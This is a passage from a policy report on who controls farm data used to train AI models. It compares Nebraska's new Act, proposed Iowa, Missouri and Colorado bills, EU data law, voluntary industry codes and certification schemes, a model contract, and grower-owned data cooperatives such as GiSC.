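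From 1 January 2027, every new contract for collecting or processing agricultural data in the state must include a clause prohibiting sale of the data without the producer's express written consent. A term that waives the Act's protections is void. The National Agricultural Law Center, a research centre, reads the Act as voiding any agreement that lacks the new clause, but the text voids only waivers. Contracts made before the Act took effect keep their terms, so a grower who accepted a platform's conditions in 2019 may get little protection from the Act until the two sides make a new contract.

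### Bills in other states

Legislators in Iowa and Missouri proposed much stronger measures in 2026. Iowa's *House File 2763* is a right-to-repair bill with a chapter on data, and Missouri's *House Bill No. 3409* deals only with farm data.

| | Nebraska Act | Iowa bill | Missouri bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns a model trained on the records | Outside the Act | Each contributing producer, in full | Each contributor, in proportion to its data |
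| Consent before training | No | Not expressly, but the company must pay | Yes |
| Right to a copy | No | Yes | Yes, for the past five years |
| Right to deletion | No | Yes | Yes, with a written certificate |
| Who can go to court | Attorney general | Attorney general and producers | Attorney general and producers |
| Civil penalty per violation | $1,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $50,000 for each day |

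Derek Wulf, a Republican who supported the Iowa bill, summed up the right-to-repair principle as "if you bought it, you own it", according to Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026). The principle works well for a tractor but badly for an AI model trained on data from many farms. If a company transforms producers' data, the bill gives those producers full ownership rights in the result, including the right to sell it. A model trained on records from 10,000 farms would therefore have 10,000 full owners, any of whom could license it to a rival.

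The Missouri bill avoids this by dividing ownership in proportion to each contributor's data. In the earlier invented example, the developer's model was worth $83.3 million with 10,000 equal farms, so each farm's share would be $8,333. The developer would lose only $1,389 if one farm left, so proportional ownership would entitle a farm to six times what it could get by threatening to leave. The example overstates the gain, because some of a real model's value comes from engineers and computers. The bill also doesn't explain how to measure a contribution. Acreage is easy to count, but a farm with unusual soil may improve the model far more than an ordinary farm of the same size.

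Both bills also raise a problem under federal copyright law, which normally gives copyright first to whoever created the work. A state that awarded farmers the copyright in a company's model would therefore probably face a legal challenge. The Missouri bill disclaims any conflict with the federal copyright statute, so it is unclear how much of the ownership it grants would remain.

Under both bills, crop data from rented land would belong to the landowner unless a written agreement provides otherwise. The Iowa bill elsewhere gives ownership to the producer who generates the data, a term that includes tenants, so its two provisions are hard to reconcile. Another weakness of the Iowa bill is that its penalties and right to sue apply to the section on selling data and sharing revenue, but not to the section that contains the rights to a copy, to deletion and to information about use.

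Only the Missouri bill tries to change the market. It would stop any company from collecting data on more than 25 percent of a county's farm acreage. This would give rivals some room but also shrink the data pools that make the models useful. Farmer-owned cooperatives would be exempt if they used the data solely for their members' benefit and did not resell it. A cooperative that licensed its members' records to an AI developer might lose the exemption, so the bill would do more to help cooperatives hold data than bargain over it.

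None of these bills became law. The Iowa House passed its bill on 27 April, but the Senate did not advance it, according to a Farmers Union opinion piece summarised in Ground News' *Legislature adjourns with work left undone*. LegiList's *HB 3409* (2026) shows that the Missouri bill did not go to a committee until 15 May, and LegiScan's *Missouri Legislature* (2026) lists the session as closed. In Colorado, a House committee rejected a similar bill by 8 votes to 5 on 16 March, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2026). That bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Agricultural Data Ownership and Market Competition Act* (2026), would have asked voters to approve an excise tax on sales of transformed data to fund loans for young farmers. An amendment, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026), would have made data companies fiduciaries,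 bound to act in the producer's best interests. In 2023, Montana legislators rejected a more modest bill that, according to Vilonen and Vivek, would have required disclosure and let producers opt out of the sale of their data.

### The federal farm bill

Congress has been working on its first full farm bill since 2018. The House passed a version on 30 April 2026, and the Senate's agriculture committee acted on its own version in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Farm Bill* (2026). Cameron (2026) reported in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* that negotiators released an agreed text on 6 December and that Congress had until 11 December to pass it as part of a spending package.

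The House proposals on precision agriculture deal with standards and subsidies. One would have the agriculture department work with the national standards institute on an industry standard, according to AgNavigator's *What the U.S. farm bill could mean for the future* (2026). Another would add precision agriculture to the technologies for which a conservation programme pays 90 percent of the cost, according to a House Agriculture Committee summary (2026). As those sources describe them, neither proposal gives farmers any right over the data the equipment collects.

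Pahnke (2026), in *The 2026 farm bill quietly hands big tech control over American farmland*, objects that the public would pay for the machines while private companies led in setting standards. He is an officer of the campaign group Family Farm Defenders and opposes the subsidy in general, so his account is partisan. But the subsidy would be an unusual opportunity, because a government that pays nine-tenths of the cost of a sensor could insist that the farmer be able to export the sensor's records and refuse to let them be used for AI training.

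### The European Union's approach

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives rights to the "user" of a connected product, meaning the person who owns, rents or leases it. It covers tractors as well as household appliances. A Dutch farmer who leases a combine can, at no charge, ask the manufacturer for the data the machine generates and have it sent to someone else, such as a cooperative or a rival software company. The manufacturer can charge the recipient reasonable compensation, but no more than its own costs if the recipient is a small or medium-sized firm.

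The Act also allows the manufacturer to use non-personal data from the machine only under a contract with the user, and bars it from using the data to work out the user's finances or production methods in ways that would damage the user's commercial position. On paper this is stronger than Nebraska's rule. The Kearney grower's platform can train a model because Nebraska's statute lists training as a service, while an equivalent Dutch platform needs a term in the contract. But a company can put that term in the standard agreement that comes with the machine. The Act makes unfair terms on data unenforceable when one business imposes them on another, so a farmer could try to argue that a blanket permission to train is unfair.

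The right to a copy has limits that matter for AI. The Act covers raw data and data with basic processing but not insights that a company derives with its own complex algorithms, so a farmer can get the yield readings but has no claim on the model. The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing machine, and a manufacturer can sometimes withhold trade secrets. According to Berisha and colleagues, the legal scholar Can Atik (2022) argues that the Act also doesn't cover crop-analysis apps with no direct link to machinery. Atik wants farming-specific rules on common data formats, the transfer of historical records and access to data that doesn't come from machines. The gap in historical records is a serious problem for anyone training a yield model, which needs data from many seasons.

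A farmer working alone may have little use for even a complete copy of their data. Berisha and colleagues cite Fraser's argument that open data does not empower people who lack the skills and computers to analyse it. The right to share data matters more, because it could let many farmers pool their records in one organisation. The earlier simulations of users contributing data to a rival suggest that such a pool could be useful even if only a fairly small share of users contributed.

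The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, defines data cooperative services as those of a body whose members are individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms. The body's main aims must include helping members to exercise their rights and negotiating the terms on which others process their data. This amounts to collective bargaining over data, but the Act does not oblige companies to negotiate, and whether joint negotiation is lawful depends on competition law. A provider of these services must notify a national authority, run them through a separate legal entity and not use the data for its own purposes. A cooperative that wanted to train its own model on the pooled records would therefore have to keep that work apart from the regulated service.

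In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify these laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. It would fold what remains of the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, make registration of intermediaries voluntary, and replace the requirement for a separate legal entity with a lighter requirement to separate functions. Small farm data cooperatives would be cheaper to run, but unregistered ones would have no official status to show wary farmers. The package would also let manufacturers refuse to hand over trade secrets when there is a high risk that the secrets would reach countries with weaker protection. This change favors manufacturers, because they make the initial decision on whether to refuse.

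### Does ownership bring leverage?

The argument that the law gives farmers bargaining power starts from their ownership of their records. Because owners can refuse a use, companies have to ask permission, and because companies need the records, they have to offer something in return.

Atik doubts that ownership suits farm data, because the data is easy to copy and because farmers and technology companies produce it together. A yield reading, for example, depends on the farmer's crop, the landlord's soil and the manufacturer's sensor. Supporters of ownership can reply that the law already provides for joint property, and that an imperfect rule made by a legislature is better than one written by the company. Berisha and colleagues reviewed research published up to 2024 and found no legal framework that explicitly made farmers the owners of their data. Nebraska's legislature has since done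 so, which leaves the harder question of what farmers gain from ownership.

Owning data does little for farmers who would lose a service they need if they refused to share it. Nebraska's final text does not stop a platform from requiring signed consent to sale as a condition of an account, because it omits the 2025 draft's ban on penalising refusal. Better drafting could fix this, as in the Missouri bill, which forbids companies to make access to equipment or services depend on unnecessary data sharing. But such a ban on retaliation would protect farmers equally well if they did not own their data.

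Companies need the pooled records, but they can do without those of almost any one farm, and a statute doesn't change that. The best argument for ownership is that requiring signatures before training would make developers bargain when contributors have the most leverage. Owners can also assign their rights to a group, which then has something exclusive to sell. Nebraska's Act provides for neither, since companies can train without asking and keep their nonexclusive right whatever the grower does. A stronger statute could provide for both, though developers could still buy signatures one farm at a time.

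Griffin and colleagues write that "ownership says little about who captures the value" once companies have trained AI on the data. The Iowa and Missouri bills try to address this by extending ownership to the model, but doing so raises the copyright and measurement problems. A levy like Colorado's would avoid both, because nobody would have to prove what a given farm had contributed. But it would pay farmers as a class and give none of them a say in how companies use their records.

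Strong ownership rules could help the largest platforms. Berisha and colleagues cite Sykuta's 2016 warning that such rules might keep farmers from sharing data with alternative providers, whose services would then get worse. A strict consent rule is also less of a burden for a company that already has a large pool of data than for a newcomer with none. The EU's right to share instead makes it easier for farmers to give their data to other providers.

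Berisha and colleagues would replace ownership with "data sovereignty", the lasting ability to set, monitor and revoke the conditions on which others use the data. They want enforceable rights that belong to farmers by default, affordable and preferably open-source technical systems, and a place for farmers in running them. Griffin and colleagues would look at whether farmers know when companies train on their data, can opt out, understand automated recommendations and can move their records elsewhere. A legislature could grant all of this without recognizing anyone as the data's owner. These measures are mostly oversight. They would not raise the price of a yield map, but they would let a farmer know about the training and stop it. Griffin and colleagues are pessimistic, and expect people to get around such protections in the name of innovation.

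## Codes of practice, certification and standard contracts

In most places, contracts rather than statutes govern farm data, so farm organisations have tried to improve the contracts. Since 2014 they have written voluntary codes, often with the companies, in the United States, New Zealand, the European Union and Australia. The codes list what companies should put in their terms. Some offer a seal to companies whose terms comply, and one American group also publishes a standard contract that any company can copy.

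### Consent by contract

A platform gets permission to use farm data when the farmer accepts its terms, usually by ticking a box. Courts generally treat the tick as agreement to the whole document, whether or not the farmer read it. In *What's behind the ag-data logo?*, a study of the American and New Zealand codes, Sanderson, Wiseman and Poncini (2018) explain that one farm may have separate contracts with a fertiliser supplier, a drone operator, a soil laboratory and an agronomist, each with different data terms and links to further policies deep in a website.

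Few people read standard terms before accepting them. *Data Governance in the Dairy Industry* (Cue, Doornink and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which 97 percent of people accepted online terms unread, and those who claimed to have read them had spent 73 seconds on documents that take about half an hour. It also reports an unpublished survey by the University of Wisconsin-Madison's Dairy Brain project, in which 92 percent of respondents rarely read terms and conditions. In the same survey, 59 percent of farmers said they had signed no data-sharing agreement in the past five years and another 22 percent did not know, so at most 19 percent remembered signing one. The paper points out that all farmers end up sharing data in one way or another, so many must have consented without noticing.

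Reading contracts more carefully would only partly help farmers. Cue and colleagues relay an argument, drawn from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that a contract creates limited trust when only one side is expert in the subject. A farmer who understands a clause and dislikes it can still only refuse the whole service. A code of practice lets farmers' associations and lawyers argue over terms on their behalf, but it doesn't give those associations anything to withhold.

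### The 2014 principles

In 2013 the seed company Monsanto bought Climate, which Bayer now owns, for $930 million. DuPont, Dow and John Deere were also offering to collect and analyse farmers' data for a fee. MPR News' *Big data companies agree* (2014) reported that some farmers feared details of their operations would become public, while others wondered what companies would do with their new ability to monitor large areas of farmland. Farmers also asked whether they could get their data back, according to Ag Data Transparent's *11 Questions, 11 Days*.

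Members of the American Farm Bureau Federation, a national farmers' organisation, raised the issue at its annual convention in early 2014, according to Farm Progress (2014). Nearly a year of talks followed, according to DTN's *Farm Groups Agree on Big Data* (2014). The Farm Bureau, the National Farmers Union and the national associations for maize, soybeans, wheat and sorghum led the discussions. They negotiated with John Deere, CNH Industrial, AGCO, Monsanto, DuPont Pioneer, Beck's Hybrids and Dow, according to congressional testimony by Todd Janzen, an Indiana lawyer who now administers the certification scheme that grew out of the talks.

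Six farm groups and six companies had signed the first version of the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Privacy and Security Principles of Farm Data* by 13 November 2014. By January 2015, AGCO, CNH, Syngenta and the Grower Information Services Cooperative, a data cooperative run by growers, had also signed. The companies had reason to sign because they could not sell data services to farmers who were afraid to use them. This gave farmers some leverage, but only enough to win reassurance, which is roughly what the companies gave.

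The principles cover 13 topics, including consent, portability, notice of changes and what happens when a contract ends. The best-known line is "We believe farmers own information generated on their farming operations." The next sentence makes the farmer responsible for agreeing on data use with everyone else with an economic interest, such as the landowner, the cooperative and the owner of the machinery.

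More than 37 companies pledged to uphold the principles, and "many failed to live up to that pledge", according to Precision Farming Dealer (2024). The pledge was not a contract with any farmer, and nobody had the job of hearing complaints or imposing penalties. If a company broke the pledge, a farmer could sue only if the company had also broken its own terms. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, but no farmer can make it take a case. Otherwise, farmers could only leave and complain in public, as they did in 2020 over Climate's partnership with the land-rental company Tillable.

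Janzen had expected companies to change their contracts quickly. Two years later he wrote in Precision Farming Dealer that many still did not understand the point. He called the statement that farmers own their data "an empty promise" if the contract does not protect the data as a trade secret.

### The Ag Data Transparent seal

The Farm Bureau and its partners launched a certification scheme in 2016 to check contracts against the principles. A non-profit corporation, Ag Data Transparent, now runs it. A company that wants the seal answers 11 questions about a product and links each answer to its contracts. The questions, as published in LexBlog's *Ag Data Transparent 11 certification questions* (2021), include what categories of data the company collects, whether its agreements address ownership, and whether users can opt out of aggregated datasets that other users can see.

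Janzen's law firm compares the answers with the contracts. If they match and are complete, Ag Data Transparent publishes the answers and licenses the seal. Otherwise, the firm privately suggests changes, and the company can make them or withdraw. Under Ag Data Transparent's *Master Services Agreement* (2023), the organisation may not reveal that a company applied and withdrew, so it cannot tell farmers which of these companies fell short. Certification costs $2,500 to $7,500 depending on the company's revenue, and renewal costs half as much each year.

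The scheme's board includes both farm groups and technology companies, and a majority of the farmer-led organisations must approve all significant decisions. This lets farmers block a weaker standard, but they have no comparable vote on what any certified company does with its records.

The seal mostly certifies disclosure. Many of the questions ask whether a company does something, and a clear "no" is as informative to the farmer as a "yes". Climate's answers appear on the scheme's website, though its FAQ lists no opt-out from research. Two platforms can therefore display the same seal when only one lets farmers opt out, and a farmer who looks only at the seal won't see the difference. Sanderson and colleagues warn of this kind of misreading, citing Australia's National Heart Foundation, whose tick of approval ended up on certain McDonald's meals.

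Ag Data Transparent reviews companies' contracts but does not inspect their servers. A certified company should report any contract change that would make one of its published answers misleading, and the board can vote to expel a member that acts against the organisation's mission. The organisation can also sue over misuse of the seal and recover its legal costs. Farmers are not parties to this agreement, so it gives them no claim of their own.

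In 2024 the members unanimously adopted updated principles. Under the new text, companies "should explain whether ag data will be used in training machine learning" or AI models. A company could satisfy this with one sentence in its terms of service, such as "we use your data to train our models". Companies should also explain whether users can opt out of aggregated datasets, but they are not expected to allow it. These expectations are "not mandatory" for members, who "should strive" to put them in their contracts.

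### The 2025 model agreement

Ag Data Transparent first published a model contract around 2020 because companies kept asking how to write one. Companies and others have downloaded it hundreds of times, according to AgWeb's *Closing the Transparency Gap*. The current version dates from 1 November 2025, and Janzen explains the changes in *Ag Data Transparent Definitions Updated*.

The agreement sorts information into three kinds. Ag Data covers categories of the farm's own records and belongs to the farmer. Usage Data records how and when someone uses the service and belongs to the company. Derived Data is whatever the company creates or infers from farm records, apart from the records themselves, and also belongs to the company. The farmer grants the company a licence to make Derived Data, to combine the farm's records with other farms', and to train AI models on them, as long as the models'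 results do not disclose the farmer's data outside the company. The company may not sublicense the records without the farmer's consent.

Suppose a grower in central Illinois joins a platform that uses this agreement unchanged. She accepts the terms in March, and her combine uploads the maize harvest data in October. In January the company trains a seeding-rate model on data from her fields and those of 9,999 other farms. The company does not have to ask her, because she agreed in March, before she had any harvest data to bargain with.

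The company then sells recommendations to her neighbours. This is allowed because a recommended seeding rate for the farm next door does not reveal her yields. But if she is the only grower in the county with a certain hybrid on a certain soil, the model's yield prediction for that combination might be very close to her actual yield. That could breach the agreement, but she could object only if she knew about the prediction and where it came from. The condition also covers only disclosure outside the company, so it does not stop the company's sales staff from learning which customers have the best fields.

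If a seed company offers to buy a farmer's raw yield maps, her agreement with the platform helps her, because the platform needs her consent to sublicense them. If the seed company licenses the platform's trained model instead, the platform will probably treat the model as Derived Data and keep the money.

In June she deletes her records, which she can do at any time while her account is active. If she had closed the account first, she would have had 30 days to request deletion. The company must remove her Ag Data, but it keeps the Usage Data and the Derived Data. Janzen mentions no duty to retrain the model. Deletion therefore keeps her harvest out of the next model, but the January model still uses what it learned from her fields.

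A farmer could protect herself better by downloading her data after each harvest and deleting it from the platform before the next round of training. But she would need to know when the company trains, and she would lose the platform's analysis of her past seasons.

The model agreement is still better for the farmer than a contract that doesn't mention training. It discloses that training will happen, requires her consent before the company can sublicense her records, and gives her a dependable right to delete them. Nebraska's new Act lets a platform train on her records without putting any of this in the contract. But the model agreement makes training a condition of the service, when training could have been a separate choice with its own signature. Companies that adopt the agreement in good faith will therefore tend to copy a default that favours them.

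### The European, New Zealand and Australian codes

| | Who wrote it | Who checks compliance | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2014, updated 2024) | Farm groups and companies, led by the Farm Bureau | A law firm reads the contracts of companies that apply | Loss of the seal |
| New Zealand (2014) | Six farming, dairy and veterinary bodies | The company audits itself and a panel reviews the result | Loss of accreditation, or prosecution for a knowingly false declaration |
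| European Union (2018) | Nine farming and industry associations | Nobody | Nothing under the code |
| Australia (certification since 2023) | The National Farmers' Federation, after consulting industry | Federation staff read documents and a panel decides | Probation, suspension or cancellation |

The European code goes furthest of the four on money. Copa-Cogeca, the federation of farmers and cooperatives, launched it in April 2018 with the machinery makers' association CEMA and the associations of the seed, feed, fertiliser and pesticide industries, among others. Two more associations signed later, according to CLIMMAR's *The EU Code of Conduct on Agricultural Data Sharing*.

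CEMA's *EU Code of conduct on agricultural data sharing by contractual agreement* (2020) recognises the right of the "data originator", usually the farmer, to benefit from the use of the data or be compensated for it. The benefit can be services or better products, so a free app might be enough. Under the code, a company should not change the contract without the farmer's prior consent. If it wants to sell data to a buyer the contract does not mention, the farmer can refuse "without financial or other repercussions". Companies also should not use the data to judge whether a farmer can afford a machine.

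Under the code, the farmer's right to control data does not extend to information that a company generates by processing many farms' records, which would include a trained model. The contract should still cover the supply of data for that purpose. Compliance is voluntary and uncertified, and the signatories disclaim liability for any damage that results from using the code. The EU's Data Act has since made some of the code's ideas binding law, such as the right to have machine data sent elsewhere.

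New Zealand's code is less ambitious but has a better compliance check. Its sponsors included DairyNZ, the farmers' lobby Federated Farmers and the Veterinary Association, according to Scoop's *New code to speed up rate of innovation in NZ rural industry*. DairyNZ and the agriculture ministry paid for the early work. A company must disclose what rights it asserts over the data and what rights the farmer has, but the code does not set those rights. The company audits itself against a checklist and signs a statutory declaration that it complies, and a false declaration can lead to criminal charges. A panel reviews the evidence, and accredited companies face another review every three years.

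Australia's scheme is the strictest on paper. The National Farmers' Federation's *New certification scheme to protect farm data* described it as building on the American and New Zealand schemes. The federation certifies only products that comply fully with its code. Unlike Ag Data Transparent, it will publish an audit report even on a product that falls short. A five-member panel of farmers and legal and technology experts decides on certification. Under the federation's *NFF Data Code* (2023), a company that loses or gives up its certification has three months to tell its users. This sanction could hurt the company because the news reaches customers who relied on the mark.

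The federation admits that it can review only the documents a company submits and cannot audit what happens inside the company's systems. An officer of the company must sign a declaration, so Australia's law against misleading statements applies, but an independent audit is optional. Farmers can complain in confidence. The federation may then put the product on probation or cancel its certification, but it will not settle the dispute or "make good any wrongdoing", including data breaches. Farmers have to seek remedies under contract and consumer law.

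### Whether the codes changed anything

Companies were slow to join. Nine had completed the American certification, Ag Data Transparent, by November 2017, 13 by July 2018 and more than 40 by 2024. New Zealand had accredited five by July 2018. In Australia, the National Farmers' Federation's *Register of Providers* lists 14 certified products, none from a big machinery maker or seed company. Sanderson and colleagues cite research by Potoski and Prakash on voluntary environmental programmes, which found that it is hard for a scheme to have both strict standards and many members. The farm data schemes fit that pattern, though Australia is also a much smaller market than the United States.

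Membership in a scheme doesn't show that a company's contracts improved. In February 2018, John Deere became the first major company to earn the American seal. Sanderson and colleagues asked how, if at all, this had changed its data practices, but they had no answer. The best evidence of change comes from Australia, where the National Farmers' Federation's *Assessment and certification* reports that several companies rewrote their terms to comply. It doesn't name them, and the federation has an interest in the scheme's success. The American scheme may also have led companies to revise their terms, but it keeps such revisions confidential.

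Nine years after the American principles, Kaur and Dara still found that few agreements mentioned ownership. Vilonen and Vivek reported that nearly all agreements are hard to read, which suggests that the codes' call for simple language had little effect on the industry as a whole. Neither reported result separates companies that had joined a code from those that had not. A fair test of the codes would compare the same companies' contracts before and after they joined.

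The surveys of farmers have a similar gap, because they describe views from before Australia had a code and soon after the American scheme began. In a 2016 Farm Bureau poll of more than 400 farmers, 77 percent were concerned about who could access their data. Sanderson and colleagues cite an Australian study in which 56 percent of respondents had little or no trust in agribusiness to keep their data private. In a survey of Australian producers, 47 percent said they had no understanding of a data contract's terms before signing up, and another 27 percent had little. These figures could serve as a baseline for measuring progress.

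Nobody appears to have repeated the questions. A 2024 survey by Ag Data Transparent, the research consortium NASA Acres and Farm Journal's Trust in Food initiative found that farmers believe they own their data but want help using it. In late 2025 Janzen told AgWeb that farmers still had "a great deal of concern" and that AI had revived the argument. The codes evidently haven't settled that argument, but without them farmers might trust companies even less.

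### The case for clear terms

Supporters of the codes can reply that the codes should be judged by how easily farmers can compare products, not by trust. In his testimony, Janzen argued that two similar products might come with very different sets of contracts. If both companies answer the same 11 questions, a farmer can compare the answers in a few minutes. In the National Farmers' Federation's *New scheme to protect farm data reaches major milestone*, David Jochinke, who chairs the Australian panel, calls the federation's code a yardstick for what can otherwise be "an overwhelming minefield". A farm lender or a cooperative could use the same answers on behalf of hundreds of members.

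This defence is sound as far as it goes, and the scheme is cheap and needs no legislation. Published answers give farmers some oversight by showing what a company has promised and making a broken promise easier to spot. They give farmers leverage only if farmers compare companies' answers and act on the differences, and companies expect to lose customers as a result. That requires rival platforms with different terms, and records that farmers can easily move between them. Janzen told AgWeb that mergers and closures have left fewer companies in the market than when the scheme began. If every remaining platform trains on customers' data, clear terms will only show farmers that they can't avoid it by switching.

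### A Farmers Bill of Rights

Cue and colleagues, a group of dairy researchers and industry professionals, compared the four codes and concluded that because all of them are voluntary, they can serve only as guidelines for a formal contract. They propose a Farmers Bill of Rights to set common rules on data ownership and transparency in data sharing. They favour federal regulation and suggest borrowing from HIPAA, the 1996 American law that protects patients' health information, so that farmers would have legal recourse when a company mishandles their data. They also ask whether farmers should receive discounts or payments for joining large shared datasets.

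HIPAA is a useful model for dealing with leaks but a poor one for AI training, because it does not restrict the use of properly de-identified health records. A farm version would let companies train on anonymised yield maps. Cue and colleagues also note that anonymity can fail as re-identification techniques improve, and that some dairy data cannot be anonymous at all. Genetic evaluation, for instance, requires each cow's identity and pedigree.

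A second group from the same Wisconsin network considered the question in 2024. In *Data Ownership and Privacy in Dairy Farming*, Barton, Burchard and colleagues (2025) agreed unanimously that farmers own the data from their farms. They disagreed about how farmers could keep control of processed data, in which they include predictive models. They acknowledge that few active farmers took part.

Barton and colleagues also suggest that farmers who keep their records out of a pool could pay more for the tools that a producer-owned organisation builds from it. This would discourage free riding, but it would also charge farmers for refusing to share their data, which the European code rules out when a company wants to sell a farmer's data to a new buyer. The case for charging is stronger when the farmers who pay the fee also own the organisation that sets it.

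## Cooperatives and exchanges that hold growers' crop data

Farmers who own the organisation that holds their records can write its data terms instead of accepting a company's. A group of Texas growers set out to do this in 2012. Farm organisations in Europe have since built services that let farmers decide who receives their data, though farmers rarely own these services directly.

### Ownership, votes and surplus

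A data cooperative holds or manages data for its members, who own and govern the cooperative. Members elect the board, usually with one vote each regardless of farm size, and outsiders cannot buy control. If the cooperative makes a surplus, it can pay members patronage dividends based on how much business each did with it, whereas an ordinary company pays shareholders according to how much they invested.

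A data exchange passes data from one party to another with the farmer's permission, and need not pool it. A company, a public institute or a cooperative can run one. In a data trust, trustees hold the data, or rights over it, and have a legal duty to act for the people it came from, who usually cannot vote the trustees out. An investor-owned network may pool members' records as a cooperative does, but its shareholders choose the board and keep the profits.

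Real organisations mix these forms. MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative that Mendonça and colleagues describe, combines a data store where each person decides which doctors and researchers get access with a general assembly that governs the organisation. An organisation with "cooperative" in its name is not necessarily owned by the people it serves. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *UNL faculty continue leadership in creation of national ag data network* describes a planned National Agricultural Producers Data Cooperative, a network of repositories led by university faculty and funded by the US Department of Agriculture. It might serve farmers well, but neither its leadership nor its funding makes farmers its owners.

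Farmers Business Network (FBN) is harder to classify. It calls its customers members, and the seed invoices they upload let FBN show them what other farmers paid for the same product. A farmer who knows that a neighbour paid less can press the dealer for a better price. But FBN's money came from investors, including Google's venture capital arm, and a farmer who dislikes a new use of the records can leave but cannot vote the directors out. Bill Oemichen, who teaches law at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, lists FBN with Bayer, Deere and Cargill among the companies that collect and use farm data, in Dairy Herd Management's *Who Really Owns Your Farm's Data?*

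FBN is therefore an investor-owned network. It has given its members some leverage against seed and chemical dealers, but that leverage doesn't help them change FBN's own terms.

### A data cooperative from West Texas

The Grower Information Services Cooperative (GiSC) grew out of two friends' trouble with farm paperwork. In 2010 Billy Tiller, who farmed cotton, sorghum and sunflowers near Lubbock, and Monty Edwards, a crop insurance agent, were struggling with the forms that farm programmes and insurers require, and they looked for an easier way to move information between Tiller's farm and the firms that served it. According to Tiller (2015), in his testimony to the House agriculture committee, *Statement of Billy Tiller*, they decided that farmers could profit from the new market in farm data only by combining their records through an organisation they trusted. GiSC received its charter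 in late 2012.

GiSC's platform, AgXchange, opened in 2015 and organised records by field. The agriculture department's Farm Service Agency keeps a map of field boundaries for every registered farm. A 2008 law restricts public access to those maps but lets farmers ask for their own, though this was difficult in practice. GiSC signed a memorandum with the agency and began to receive some members' maps on their behalf, with their consent. Members could then attach a yield file, a scanned invoice or an insurance form to the land it concerned. They also chose who could send records to their account and who could read them.

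By October 2015 GiSC had 1,300 members in 37 states and was replacing its volunteers with paid staff. Tiller told the committee that GiSC had talked to more than 10,000 growers, that 99.9 percent liked the idea, and that most who had not joined seemed likely to once AgXchange was running. In July 2017 AgXchange was running and membership was free, but GiSC had only 1,400 members in 41 states.

Tiller was much less hopeful when he testified again that month. He said GiSC had struggled to raise money for its platform, especially because members were to own it, and that farmers' adoption of data tools in general was "anemic" (Tiller (2017), in *Statement of Billy Tiller*). Many growers never recorded in the planter's computer which seed they had loaded, and Tiller guessed that the most widely planted corn variety in the machines' records was "CORN". This is a serious gap for anyone training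 a yield model, because the model can't compare unnamed hybrids. A farmer hurrying to beat the weather has little reason to enter the name, since the resulting advice will be useful only if thousands of other farmers do the same.

Suppliers were reluctant too. Tiller said he was "confounded" that most of the partners growers trusted, such as input providers, did not want customers to combine data from their services with other records, let alone with other farmers' records. Many required the data to stay in their own systems. GiSC had hoped everyone would send data to it as a neutral place, but the companies that held the data did not need one.

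### GiSC's partners

GiSC looked for partners that could supply the technology it lacked. In 2016 it signed agreements with the Canadian precision farming company Farmers Edge (2016) and with Farmobile, a Kansas data company. In March 2017 it announced that it would merge platforms with the Agricultural Data Coalition, a non-profit whose 14 founding members included universities, the technology firms Raven and Topcon, and the machinery makers AGCO and CNH. The American Farm Bureau Federation supported the coalition. Hopkins reported in *Data Coalition, Growers Join To Launch National Ag Data Cooperative* that GiSC was to be renamed the Growers Agricultural Data Cooperative, and that growers would control the combined data and could share records with university researchers.

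Four months later, Tiller was still using the old name. He told Congress only that the two organisations were looking for synergies and ways to cooperate. He also described AgSimp, a different platform that GiSC was preparing with a company called Ag Simplicity.

In 2018 GiSC joined IBM and Main Street Data to offer growers an analysis service. The service's first tool, the Validator, compared a farmer's yields with the potential of each part of the field and ranked them, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, against the yields of farmers in similar conditions. IBM supplied weather models. According to AgFunderNews' *How Will Grower-Owned Digital Ag Tools Change the Game?*, GiSC held a minority stake in the venture so that growers would own part of the software. Membership now cost $500 a year, and some tools also carried a per-acre charge. GiSC offered refunds to members who gave a reason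 for leaving, according to Co-op News' *Farmer-owned data co-op offers new insights on crop yields*.

The yield data behind the Validator came mainly from Main Street Data, which had collected it over eight years from 350 combines in more than 26 states. GiSC's members were therefore customers for a model built largely on data from other people's harvests. They could have refused to buy the tool, but Main Street Data did not need their records to build it. A minority stake might have earned them a share of the profit, but it would not have let them decide how the data was used.

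### Two dollars an acre

Farmobile made one of the few public cash offers for farm data. Its device, a small box that plugs into the cab, records what the tractor and combine do and sends the records to the farmer's account. In spring 2016 Farmobile opened a Data Store in Minnesota that guaranteed $2 an acre, up to a total of $1 million, enough for 500,000 acres. In July it removed the limit and opened the offer to any farmer in the state who collected that autumn's harvest records with its device and supplied the planting records.

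The guarantee comes to $200 a season on a 100-acre field, before subtracting any cost for the device. The better seeding rate in the earlier invented example was worth $540 on a field of the same size, and a farmer could get both. A yield map is much less useful to a buyer who does not know what was planted, which would explain the insistence on planting data as well as harvest data.

Jason Ward, who then ran GiSC, welcomed the store because it "begins to define a tangible value for the data". The price applied in one state, and Farmobile set it as a promotion. GiSC announced its partnership with Farmobile at the same time as the larger offer, and Farmobile said that access to more farmers had made the expansion possible. GiSC may have helped to widen the offer, but Farmobile had set the rate before the two became partners.

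At $2 an acre, Bayer would pay $440 million a year for records covering the 220 million acres on FieldView. Its customers already provide these records in exchange for software.

### Who governed GiSC, and what members received

GiSC's board consisted of growers from different regions who raised different crops. The founding directors were still serving in 2020, eight years after the charter, according to Texas Tech University's *GiSC Bridges Gap Between Farming and Innovation* (2020). Members may have been content with them or taken little interest in elections. By then the owners also included cotton marketing cooperatives, cotton gins, and cooperatives that sell fuel, seed and chemicals. Farmers own many of these businesses but also trade with them, so the businesses' interests in the data could differ from a grower's.

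According to the cooperative's certification answers in Ag Data Transparent's *GiSC*, a member's records stay out of any pool unless the member opts in, and GiSC must ask before sharing them with a third party. These terms are better than FieldView's, which allow research on a customer's records without a separate choice. But once a member has opted in, GiSC can use the aggregated data for any lawful purpose and sell it without asking again. That is broad enough to cover training an AI model or licensing the pool to a company that wants to train one. Members would have a say in such a deal through the board. A sale of the cooperative itself needs the consent of a majority of members, and members then have at least 30 days after the transfer to delete their data.

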